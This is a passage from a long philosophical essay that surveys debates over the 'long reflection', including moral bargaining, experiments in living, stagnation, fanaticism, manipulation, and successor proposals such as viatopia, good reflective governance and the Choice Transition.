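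During a long reflection, organisers could run a better experiment by giving separate groups the same arguments in different orders and seeing whether they reached the same conclusions after several generations. If they did not, people would know that their answers depended partly on which arguments they had considered first.

### Bargaining if agreement fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to an excellent future is partial agreement followed by trade. Some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, would find the correct moral view, want to act on it, and bargain with everyone else. For example, people with common-sense values might want a flourishing civilization in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away. Totalists could agree to leave them the Milky Way and take all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it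 wanted.

Groups could also gain from trade if they valued different places or kinds of star system, or differed in patience or willingness to take risks. Sometimes they could share resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make such bargains easier by finding trades that people would miss and making contracts nearly impossible to break.

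These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic about the future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, which still means he expects most of the possible value to be lost.

Trade helps least when several groups want as many resources as they can get for incompatible purposes. The totalists and the threshold group from the paradox would gain little by exchanging galaxies, since each would want to fill every galaxy in its own way. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship above everything but worship different gods. Either could make a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

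The people who bargain must also include some who hold the correct view. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold it. A ruling group of ten chosen at random would have only a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. Concentrated power is therefore dangerous even if the rulers are willing to trade. Majority rule has a different weakness, because most people might ban something that matters enormously to a minority.

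Threats are the main danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her part of his share. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them freely.

Threats that people carry out could do far more damage than the amount of resources devoted to them suggests. If people devoted 1 percent of all resources to carrying out threats, and each unit of those resources did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the harm would outweigh the good from the other 99 percent by 100 to 99, and the future would be worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers hesitate to publish about them because the knowledge could make threats more common.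 They think preventing threats is worth large sacrifices, but are unsure whether all groups would accept a legal system that reliably did so, or whether it would last.

People who bargain before the long reflection may give away something they would later have valued above everything else, which is a reason to reflect first. But while people are still fairly poor, many would give up distant galaxies in exchange for comfort, safety and long life. After a long period of abundance, they would already have those things and might want the galaxies too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think reflection could lead more people to adopt views on which more resources are always better.

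An advance agreement on how to divide space, like the one that could keep a pause from lasting forever, would address both concerns. People who did not yet know which moral camp they would join would have a reason to protect all the camps, including small ones, but they would lose that reason as their views hardened.

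## Whether moral learning needs action, and what could distort it

Much of the thinking in a long reflection would resemble judging trolley cases without ever having to pull the lever, because people would have agreed not to carry out their most important ideas until they had finished. Stocker doubts that they could do moral philosophy well this way. He suspects that people have to work out what is good from within real situations, where they act and live with the results. If he is right, the pause would keep people from getting some of the evidence they were waiting for.

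How serious this is depends on why action helps. Experience may give people evidence that argument can't. If so, a society could keep the pause and still allow experiments. But if people reason well only when rivals, scarcity and the risk of failure force them to, people in a safe, static society would reason badly however many experiments it allowed.

### Experiments in living

In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that imperfect people need "different experiments of living" as much as they need different opinions. He wanted people to be free to try any way of life that did not injure others, so that its worth could "be proved practically". MacAskill's morally exploratory society builds on this idea.

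The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's central example is Mill's life. His father, James Mill, raised him on Bentham's theory that pleasures differ only in amount, so a children's game can be as good as poetry. At twenty, Mill fell into a long depression. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, the crisis came as he realised he could not live by Bentham's view. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to believe that a good life requires cultivating one's character and feelings.

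Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, counts Mill's crisis as evidence against Bentham, whose theory gave Mill no remedy. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes Anderson's test, which is that a conception of the good must be compelling to the person who lives by it and must explain why that person fell into crisis and why they recovered.

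This is only one case, and it has other possible explanations. Mill began learning Greek at three, and such an education might have broken a child brought up on any theory. A follower of Bentham could also say that Mill had too little pleasure in his life and that poetry gave him more. The experiment gave Mill something he could not have got from argument, but he still needed argument to interpret it.

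Schliesser also describes an experiment on a whole village, New Lanark, which the factory owner Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and schooled his workers, delayed child labour, and made a large profit. He said the village had proved principles applicable to "all times, persons, and circumstances". But he did not share his data, and he taught the villagers his principles from their early childhood, so their approval was weak evidence that the principles were right. The same doubt would apply to a community that reports on its own experiment during a long reflection.

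### Whether results can test a value

John Arras, a bioethicist, objected to the whole idea of ethical experiments. People who act on certain values will get the kind of society those values produce, but they can't learn from the result whether they should want it. A surgeon who checks whether a patient recovered is already assuming that recovery was the right aim.

Rydenfelt (2023), in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, draws on the American philosopher John Dewey to argue that people learn about their aims as well as their methods when they get what they wanted, because they may find that it was not worth having or that they gave up too much to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Dewey would test a value judgment by having people put it into practice and see whether it solves the problem that prompted it, whether they can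 accept the consequences, and whether it helps them with new problems. They would also ask whether living by a different judgment would work better.

Dewey's reply is convincing when the people who judge the result are the ones who live with it. Someone who tries a shorter working week can discover that she values the free time less than she expected. His method helps much less with population ethics. A totalist and a critical-level theorist could accept every report from the residents of two cities, one larger and one happier, and still disagree about which city was better.

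### What the abolition of slavery suggests

Abolition is Anderson's main evidence that experience can correct moral views. According to Anderson (2015), philosophical arguments against American slavery, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines the different systems of free labour that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after emancipation. Freed people contested the terms, and in every case they obtained more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. Opponents of slavery could therefore still have a poor idea of what freedom required.

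Anderson also uses these cases to address the worry that people call any change progress if it led to their own values. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) suggests judging a change by the process that produced it instead of by its outcome. If a change came about because people reduced a bias or learned from an experiment in living, they have some reason to think it an improvement. This avoids assuming that present values are correct, but people still have to decide which processes count as learning, which again raises Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure for reflection.

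Experience was also very slow to change minds. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that many civilizations questioned slavery and slaves periodically attacked it, but no lasting moral campaign against it existed before the British one of the 1700s. He attributes this largely to slavery's economic importance. Enslaved people had known for thousands of years what slavery was like but lacked the power to make others act on that knowledge. An experiment during a long reflection could fail in the same way if the people it harmed had no say in how others interpreted it.

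### Larks's argument from stagnation

In a 2022 essay, Larks takes the more radical position that a static society would get worse at thinking. Larks grants that MacAskill does not clearly forbid economic growth, but expects that later generations could easily read his proposal as forbidding it. Larks therefore considers a society with population limits, little growth, hardly any war and no settlements beyond the solar system.

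The argument borrows Richard Dawkins's comparison of ideas with genes. An idea can spread because it helps the people who hold it survive and prosper, or because they examine it and find it convincing. It can also spread because it is fun to believe, makes believers look good, helps them claim resources, or gives them a reason to shun others. Groups that misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce. If a society removes those pressures, only deliberate reasoning is left to hold back appealing but false ideas.

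A small difference in these pressures can determine which idea most people end up holding. Suppose equal numbers of people hold an accurate idea and a more appealing rival. In each generation, the rival's appeal increases its following by 3 percent, while practical success increases the accurate idea's following by 5 percent. After 100 generations, 87 percent of these people hold the accurate idea. If the pause removes the benefit of practical success, only 5 percent do. But if open debate during the pause increases the accurate idea's following by 4 percent per generation, 72 percent hold it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how persuasive good arguments are, and MacAskill himself thinks the best moral arguments probably have only a weak influence on what people believe.

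One objection is that competition tests beliefs about the world but not moral beliefs. Larks replies that some moral truths may depend closely on facts. The value of autonomy, for example, may depend on what happens when people make their own choices. Larks puts more weight on a second reply, that practical work rewards people who follow a chain of logic and listen to new arguments, and they can then use those habits in moral philosophy. But a long reflection need not end such work, since Ord would have scientists and engineers continue throughout.

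### How good Larks's examples are

Larks gives the example of Japan's near-isolation from the 1630s to the 1850s, which produced no great advance that Larks knows of. But the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants in the 1680s, at about the same time as Leibniz. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour under general anaesthesia, about four decades before Western surgeons used ether. Japan did fall behind Europe in industry and weapons, which supports Larks on technology. Its rulers also banned Christianity and restricted foreign books, so we cannot use the example to separate the effects of isolation from those of censorship.

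Larks also argues that "woke" ideas not aimed at truth took hold more firmly in universities than in private firms, because professors lose nothing by hiring people for their opinions, whereas a firm that did so would lose money. This assumes that the ideas are false, which a moral inquiry would have to establish. The argument also overstates the role of profit, since experiments can prove physicists wrong even though they have no profits to protect.

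The slave trade is a serious counterexample to the idea that competition corrects moral mistakes. Merchants who misjudged the winds or the price of sugar went bankrupt, so competition made merchants' practical beliefs more accurate. But it did not correct their belief that owning people was acceptable, and it rewarded those who acted on that belief. War has the same limitation, since generals suffer for misjudging their supplies, while conquerors gain whatever their morals. Competition corrects a moral mistake only when the mistake puts the people who make it at a disadvantage.

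The argument about growth is harder to dismiss. In a growing economy, most people can become richer over their lives without anyone losing. Once growth stops, one person's gain has to come from someone else, and people put less effort into producing things and more into politics. Moral appeals are useful in that contest. A society of ten billion philosophers might then produce a vast amount of moral argument, much of it from groups that had already decided they deserved a larger share.

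However, a ban on settling other stars would leave room for growth for a long time. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If their energy use grew by 1 percent a year, and they could build enough in space to collect all the Sun's energy, they would reach that limit after about 3,100 years. Growth at that rate for 10,000 years would require about 10⁴³ times as much energy as people use today, but the whole Milky Way gives off only about 10²⁴ times as much, so growth would have to end even if people settled the galaxy. Larks would prefer settlement and reflection to happen together, but over 10,000 years settlement would only postpone the fight over fixed shares. A reflection of a few centuries, Ord's minimum, would largely avoid that fight.

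Growth may not prevent such fights. In a forum comment, David Althaus, who studies how dangerous people and ideologies could affect the long-term future, agrees that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. Even if an economy gives everyone a better house, it can't satisfy everyone who wants the best one.

### Evidence from migration

MacAskill's exploratory society would get some practical evidence from free migration. People who move give up homes and jobs, so their choices are more credible than their answers to a survey. Larks accepts this and notes that empires have found it harder to oppress people who could flee to the hills, but raises two objections.

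A society can be pleasant to live in because it draws on other societies. Suppose one country raises many children, who then move to a slightly happier country where hardly anyone has children. Migration would favour the second country, although it could not exist without the first. A country that was good at begging or extorting money from its neighbours would look attractive for the same reason.

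Larks also thinks MacAskill's population limits could cut off this evidence. The United States and its closest allies might already be able to conquer the world, in which case the limits could require them to stop immigration immediately. If people expected a popular country to reach its limit, they would rush to move there first. MacAskill compares the limits to antitrust law, but Larks points out that a company can lawfully become a monopoly by having better products. By analogy, a country should be free to grow if people choose to move there, though not if it captures them.

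A society could correct some of the distortions in using migration to compare countries. A full country could still count the people who applied to live there, and a lottery for places would remove the reason to rush. Researchers could track where each country's money and young adults came from, and give less weight to the popularity of countries that depended on others. But migration would still measure only what was good for the people able to move. Free settlers, for example, went to slave-owning colonies because slavery could make them rich. Farm animals and people not yet born would have no influence on the result.

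### Reflecting without emergencies

People in a secure society might also form different values because nothing was urgent. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor examines how the setting in which people reflect could affect their conclusions. His favourite is a comfortable place, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments. The outside world is paused, so the person reflecting has no poverty to relieve or factory farms to close.

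Gloor contrasts this with a remark by the writer Nate Soares, who thinks altruists need a kind of desperation. They realise they would gladly spend their lives on the world's hundredth-biggest problem, but 99 bigger ones come first. Nobody in Gloor's mansion would feel this desperation. Gloor expects people there to be less likely to build their identity around a cause, and reflection to feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel they had always dreamed of. He does not consider this change good or bad in itself.

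Whether moral learning needs direct experience could matter a great deal for downside-focused views. Someone who has nursed dying people or worked in a slaughterhouse may give extreme suffering more weight than someone who has only read about it. If a long reflection removed such experiences, those views might lose support even though no one had found a better argument against them. People would then decide whether to risk creating suffering across the galaxy when hardly anyone knew what severe suffering was like. But people who have seen terrible things may be too affected by them to weigh other goods fairly. A society could at least keep detailed testimony from the past and track whether support for a view fell as the people with relevant experience died.

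Gloor is similarly undecided about competition. People now deliberate partly to show off their intelligence, loyalty or wealth, and without that incentive they might think more carefully. But he thinks their values might also become more extreme without the need to win allies, which may keep people from adopting values that nobody could live by.

### Acting fully on an imperfect answer

*The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that people are too flawed to build superintelligent AI or other extremely powerful technologies, and that correcting the flaws will take a long process that may fail. Dai considers the name "long reflection" misleading because it suggests that people mainly need more time to think. The flaws Dai lists include having no workable moral theory, being bad at philosophy without realising it, and caring about status while seldom admitting it. Dai has hope because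 people have somehow made progress on such problems over a very long time and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

Ord replied that he agreed with most of this and saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He pictures the long reflection as a continuation of the "very messy process" by which people have improved their morals through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. This answers Stocker well, because people who argue about laws, raise children and run churches are not reflecting in a vacuum. Ord counts building a superintelligence among the radical steps to delay, and he is wary of giving the process a formal structure in case people get stuck in it.

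They still disagree about the order. Dai thinks humanity could become secure only after most of the correction is done, because flawed people might end the process early out of overconfidence or lock in a mistake. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first. He expects any traps in the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

One reader of Dai's essay doubted that any process of reflection would produce an answer safe enough to carry out in full, because the process is only a stand-in for what people care about, and the harder they pursue its result, the further they may get from what they care about. The reader gave the example of a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and hates the job within a month. She can leave, but a civilization that filled the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as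 possible, would have nobody left to notice the mistake.

A calculation shows why committing all resources to one moral conclusion is so risky. Suppose a good future needs both happiness and achievement. Let people devote a share h of their resources to happiness and the rest to achievement, and let the value of the future be 2√(h(1 − h)), which peaks at 1 when they divide resources equally. Now suppose they wrongly conclude that only happiness matters.

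| Share devoted to happiness | Value if both goods matter | Value if only happiness matters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

A small step in the wrong direction loses almost no value, but the last tenth destroys most of it. By holding back that tenth, people would give up 0.1 if their conclusion was right and preserve 0.6 if it was wrong. They should therefore hold it back unless they are more than about 86 percent sure that their conclusion is right.

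The reader recommends restraint of this kind, beginning with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. But if totalism is right about population, using only part of the universe in the way it recommends could lose most of the possible value. The reader also suggests tying the limits to humanity's values as of 2026, but points out that an earlier society that tied them to its own values might have permanently required wives to obey their husbands.

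Another reader defended a view close to the one Carlsmith examines, that people's true values are the ones they reach by a process they endorse. But that reader admitted not knowing which process to endorse. Someone in that position can make mistakes about the process, so caution about the result makes sense even without moral realism.

### Malevolence and fanaticism

The mistakes discussed so far are made by people who sincerely want to find out what is good, but not everyone does. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that some people's values may be incompatible with an excellent future even after ideal reflection. One source of such values is malevolence, which includes traits such as sadism and psychopathy. A sadist need not be wrong about any fact, including how much his victims suffer, and better information might only help him hurt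 them.

Fanaticism, the other source, often does rest on factual errors, but Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, doubts that evidence would always cure it. Some believers might decide that giving up their faith was the greatest possible evil, and use powerful AI to make the world fit their beliefs. He adds that this danger matters much more on downside-focused views than on upside-focused ones.

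Creeds that forbid doubt might spread during a long reflection. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of open-minded people adopt such a creed, and nobody ever leaves. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, fewer than 2 percent of people would still be open to argument. If 5 percent of believers left in each generation, the creed would level off at about a sixth of the population. A right to leave, and schools that prepared people to use it, could therefore do more to limit the creed's spread than any debate with believers.

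*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a mixed forecast for fanatics. They start from a weak position, reason badly and have trouble building broad alliances, but they are willing to use extreme measures, attract devoted followers, and have often done well in times of upheaval. Even without winning outright, they might permanently control a sizeable part of the universe. That would also make it less likely that moral camps could bargain if they failed to agree, since people seldom trade away what they hold sacred.

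Excluding fanatics from the reflection would also be dangerous, because somebody would have to decide who counted as one. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that confident, supposedly rational world views can be just as deadly. The reader cited the mass killing of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which Western powers encouraged and in which between 500,000 and a million people died. The organisers of a long reflection could come to hold such a view if they were certain that their method was the only rational one. Limiting what any group can do to others would be safer than judging who is fit to take part.

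### Manipulation and competition for power

People with ordinary, decent values can also go wrong if someone manipulates them. Dai lists several human flaws, including susceptibility to flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophy such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism and Marxist dialectical materialism. A long reflection would expose people to more new arguments than anyone has faced before, and advanced AI could search for the most persuasive ones. Besides a persuasive novel like Carlsmith's, Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and might feel that they had discovered a morality centred on sweets.

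A society could slow such influences down even without a rule for telling them from good arguments. It could wait a generation before acting on a new idea, to see whether the people persuaded by the idea still believed it. Some members could avoid the idea and judge its effects on the others, as friends judge whether someone has joined a cult.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would try to remove one of the main reasons for manipulation. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to become whoever can win and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. Halting competition worldwide would be very hard, so he proposes separating it from deliberation. AI systems would gain and protect resources for each person or group, while the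 people took as long as they liked to decide how to use those resources. If the systems shielded everyone well enough, a skilled competitor would have no more influence on humanity's values than an unskilled one.

Dai replied that people may have learned to deliberate only because they had to compete. By this account, modern standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through European conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without such pressure, a society's standards might quickly decay or drift, and nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano thought that losing competition would do little harm if only a few people would reason badly when left alone, but could be disastrous if nearly everyone would.

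Dai's objection resembles Larks's and has the same weakness, since conquest also spread slavery and forced conversion. But it shows that Christiano's proposal is riskier than it first appears. His AI systems would shield people from the consequences of bad thinking as well as from their rivals, so a group could reason worse every century and still keep its full share of resources.

The proposal would also still need the ban on irreversible acts. Without it, AI systems told to protect their owners' interests might race to claim other galaxies, making the most important choice while their owners spent centuries thinking. At least for space settlement, the proposal would need the same enforcement as any other long pause.

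### Which experiments a pause could allow

A reflecting society could permit a lot of action if it chose experiments that people could stop. Participants would have to be free to leave, and those made worse off would need a say in judging the result. People outside the experiment should judge it too, because Owen's villagers show how a community can learn to approve of itself. The table applies these conditions to some likely cases.

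| Experiment | What people could learn | What might become permanent | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with different laws or working hours | How well people live under each | Habits that other cities come to depend on | A fixed term and a right to leave |
| Communities without money, meat or private property | Whether the aim is worth its cost | Children who know no other life | Schooling about other ways of life |
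| Temporary changes to mood or perception | What unfamiliar experiences are like | Addiction or altered values | Short trials, with outsiders deciding on repeats |
| Virtual lives under different circumstances | How upbringing affects moral views | Harm to copies that may be conscious | No copying of minds until people understand them better |
| Settlements within the solar system | How distant societies change | Independence, and a base for reaching other stars | Inspection of launches |
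| Inherited changes to the human mind | Whether altered people live better | Descendants who judge by altered values | Wait |
| Settlements around other stars | Whether independent civilizations flourish | Settlers whom nobody can recall | Wait |

Virtual lives look most promising for the problems in Gloor's mansion. A person could live for a while as someone of another sex or class, or face a simulated famine, and return with some idea of what comfortable people overlook. Gloor also suggests testing whether someone who read the same philosophers in a different order would reach different conclusions. But he would run many of these experiments on copies of the person, and the copies might not want to take part. If they could suffer, a society that created millions of them to study ethics might be committing a serious wrong. Volunteers could take part in some of these experiments without being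 copied.

The early rows of the table are only roughly reversible. Hanson's example of cars shows how small choices can reshape a society until nobody can practically undo them, and many places would copy a successful city. The society could let some places copy it and ask others to wait, so that people could still compare them. It could also assign new rules to towns at random, as medical researchers assign treatments, to avoid crediting a rule with the virtues of the people who chose it.

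Ordinary competition could also continue without anyone leaving the solar system. Firms could go bankrupt, parties could lose elections and scientists could refute one another. This would keep much of the pressure that Larks values but leave out war, the part most likely to end in a permanent mistake. Competition would still reward firms for profitable wrongdoing, so the society would need laws to make such wrongdoing expensive.

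None of these experiments could be large enough to settle what to do with a galaxy. A town that devoted itself to bliss might discover whether its people grew bored after ten years, which would help others plan their own lives. But people planning to create trillions of minds that could not get bored would have to go far beyond that evidence, and they could test their conclusions only by taking the step that the pause was meant to delay.

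## Proposals that replace two stages with a continuing process

If people can learn some of what matters only by acting, they cannot keep reflection and action strictly separate. Several writers associated with the idea of a long reflection, including MacAskill, now have a broader goal than achieving security and then deliberating. They want society to reach a condition in which it makes good decisions about its direction, and to remain in that condition for as long as new questions arise.

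One reason to replace the two stages with a continuing process is that humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe and still end up with a mediocre future. MacAskill also now expects AI to force large decisions within years, before civilization is secure, so people would have to reflect while still in danger. He considers a centuries-long pause for deliberation politically infeasible.

### Viatopia

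MacAskill set out his wider goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future is. He told 80,000 Hours that "near-best" means at least 90 percent as good as the best future humanity could have. He compares people today to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but would do well to climb to higher ground and look around. Under this definition, the long reflection is one possible viatopia, but a society that never set aside a separate period for debate could also be one.

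MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it. He thinks their record is bad, because each generation's ideal has looked obviously wrong to its descendants. A utopian today might build an AI that follows classical utilitarianism and hand the world over to it. At the other extreme, the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly later called protopianism. People find the most urgent problems and solve them one at a time, without a picture of where society should go. MacAskill sees much to like in this but doubts that it could guide people through the arrival of superintelligence. They would face many huge problems at once, and would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

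To describe a good intermediate state without describing the destination, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
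- the ability to gain from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. Its institutions should also be hard to overthrow. He calls the whole list provisional. The biggest change from the original plan is that safety is now one good among several rather than the condition for starting the long reflection.

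### What MacAskill has made concrete

MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like. Forethought's list of his articles, which runs to June 2026, includes no second essay with that title, though he has written about several parts of the idea. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he emphasized open questions more than his own answers. He asked how widely people should share power, whether AI systems or future generations should have some of it, when to make the major decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets.

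MacAskill argues most firmly that many people should share power. Some who worry about existential risk would prefer one strong actor, or a few, to guide humanity through the danger. MacAskill replies that any single ruler would probably hold a mistaken moral view even after reflecting. He adds that the people who have won total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, were far worse than people chosen at random, and that rulers without equals lose the criticism that leads most people to rethink their values.

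This preference conflicts with his design for an international project in which a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence, and he admitted to Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between the two. He defends the project on the grounds that the likely alternative is one run by the United States alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is about 1 in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, since the same technology would tempt all five governments at once.

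MacAskill still thinks moral compromise is the most likely route to a near-best future, because WAM-convergence could fail in so many ways. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a new mechanism, proposed by his colleague Tom Davidson, that could help. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on themselves a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on some common good. Acting alone, they would all spend everything on themselves. But if they all agreed to give a dollar, each would give up one dollar and the common good would receive a million, which each of them would value as much as $1,000 spent on themselves. Selfish people could therefore vote for very high taxes.

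But each person would do better still if everyone else paid and they did not. With advanced technology, people might even remove their own concern for the common good before negotiations began, so that nobody could persuade them to contribute. MacAskill sees this as a reason for binding laws that everyone votes on. His hope of funding the common good may therefore depend on an authority strong enough to compel people, which would be harder to build if power were dispersed, as he prefers. He also described a way to do without such an authority, in which people treat their own generosity as evidence that similar beings elsewhere in a vast universe are being generous too, but he would not want to rely on such controversial premises.

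### Good reflective governance

Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a similar position earlier, in *Beyond Maxipok* (2024). "Maxipok" is Bostrom's principle that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt considers this necessary but not sufficient. He thinks a great future depends on many correct decisions, which people would almost never all make by luck. A society that guessed the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right, while a society with a 99 percent chance of answering each one correctly would have an 82 percent chance. He concludes that nearly all great futures come from some process that systematically produces good decisions.

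Cotton-Barratt then asks how people today could make such a process more likely. They can usually make specific plans for less than 20 years ahead and foresee little beyond 1,000 years. The exceptions are states that sustain themselves, which he calls basins of attraction. Extinction is one, because it is permanent. A society that reflects well could be another, because it would have good reason to pass on its decision-making methods to the next generation in at least as good a condition. He calls this the basin of good reflective governance, and people inside it could go on reflecting for as long as they existed.

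He does not want anyone to rush there, because nobody yet knows what good reflection requires and other basins look similar from outside. A thoughtful dictatorship or an AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect forever and still miss what is valuable. He worries more about leaving out something essential at the start than about including too much, because people who reflect well can discard what they don't need. But he accepts that one bad ingredient might corrupt the whole process. For now he recommends more truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, he adds that developers should give higher priority to AI systems that help people become wiser and work together.

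Cotton-Barratt mostly accepts that adequate methods of reflection would lead to similar moral conclusions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt. He says it would also be enough to make the weaker assumption that people currently have no strong reason to prefer one adequate method to another. That may be true of someone with few settled convictions, but a devout believer who expects one method to preserve the faith and another to dissolve it has a strong preference between them.

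### The Choice Transition

A society that had worked out the best future would also need the power to bring it about. *The Choice Transition* (2024), by Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, is about how anyone could gain that power. They describe history as a succession of forces, in which physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to human culture, all without foresight. People can plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but they still have little control over the largest trends. For example, millions of separate decisions to buy meat led through the market to factory farms that many people find repugnant.

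The Choice Transition would be a lasting change to a world in which someone deliberately controls which major new forces emerge. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect it to happen if a powerful enough agent or coalition sees far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces, cares a good deal about the long term, and coordinates well enough to carry out its decisions. Nobody meets these conditions on a global scale today. AI could help with foresight and coordination, but it could also make competition so fierce that nobody could control which forces emerge.

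They mean this as a description, not a goal. An immortal dictator could bring about a Choice Transition, and so could a well-informed liberal democracy in which people made most decisions separately and cooperated only to prevent trends that nobody wanted. They see a long reflection as a natural thing to do soon afterwards.

Their account exposes a gap in the original plan. A society could be safe from existential catastrophe, reflect for 10,000 years and reach the right answer, yet be unable to act on it because competition between its members kept pushing it toward other outcomes. Filling this gap, however, revives Hanson's worry about world government. One reader pointed out that most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, so the people steering society would have to control all competition, in every area, forever. The reader added that learning itself may require people to try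 many things and keep what works, which would allow blind competition to return.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask only that the people steering understand and accept new forces before those forces become very influential. Hanson's example of cars shows that even this would be hard, because thousands of households had adapted to cars before anyone could see what cities would become. If the steering worked, it would probably be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect an effective Choice Transition to lead at some point to value lock-in, perhaps after a long reflection. The power to steer would also let people carry out the results of their reflection or cut it short.

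### Extending a short deliberation

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025) describes how a society might reach a long deliberation without agreeing to one in advance. MacAskill begins with a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can keep power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to keep it for another 20, and during those 20 they find a way to keep it for 40. They could end up ruling forever without ever having a plan to do so.

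MacAskill thinks people could use the same process for a good purpose. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month and, if it needed longer, extend the pause by another month and then by several. Or, once people had built human-level AI that reliably did what they intended, the leading country could invite every other country to a constitutional convention. The delegates would have a month to decide matters such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. If a month was too short, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate. He leaves open whether the whole process would take months or thousands of years.

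In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), he proposes that countries agree beforehand on a threshold that would trigger the convention. He told 80,000 Hours that a panel of eminent researchers, including some sceptics, could judge when AI had crossed it. The convention would meet before one country had gained an irreversible advantage over the others.

The length of each extension strongly affects an agreement's chance of lasting. Suppose the first term is one month and each later term is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen terms would then cover more than 10,000 years. If each of the 16 renewals had a 95 percent chance of passing, and the agreement could break down only at a renewal, it would have a 44 percent chance of lasting that long. One-year terms would require about 10,000 renewals, and each would need a more than 99.99 percent chance of passing to give the agreement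 the same chance overall. But the seventeenth term of the doubling plan would last about 5,500 years, and people who discovered a mistake early in that term would have to wait thousands of years to correct it.

A reader of the forum version, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, similarly objected that a convention that adopts rules for a month and then for a year may be sliding into lock-in. The same reader pointed out that ambitious rulers keep wanting power, while people who deliberate may change what they want. They might realise that they need more time, as MacAskill hopes, or decide after a month that they have done enough. Another reader feared that people who favour fast technological progress would oppose even a one-month pause if they knew its supporters hoped to extend it.

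MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he opposes pausing the training of new models now, partly because less careful developers would catch up and everyone could stockpile chips, so that anyone who broke the pause could advance very suddenly. He favours slowing down later, when AI is automating AI research. But chips could pile up during that slowdown too, and each extension would then make a breach more dangerous.

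Wiblin suggested the founding of a country as a model, and MacAskill praised the United States Constitutional Convention of 1787 for setting a procedure that left room for debate and change. But the delegates also protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any amendment that would end the protection sooner. They settled a moral question to reach agreement, and the enslaved people had no vote. A convention on AI and space could make the same kind of bargain, one that harms digital minds, animals or future people.

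### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What must come first | What people may not do meanwhile | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Existential security | Take major irreversible steps of doubtful value | Humanity, through no named body | People agree or compromise, then act |
| Viatopia | No single condition; low risk is one of several goods | Close off many possible futures | Many people with a share of power, by a method still to be chosen | Society reaches a near-best future |
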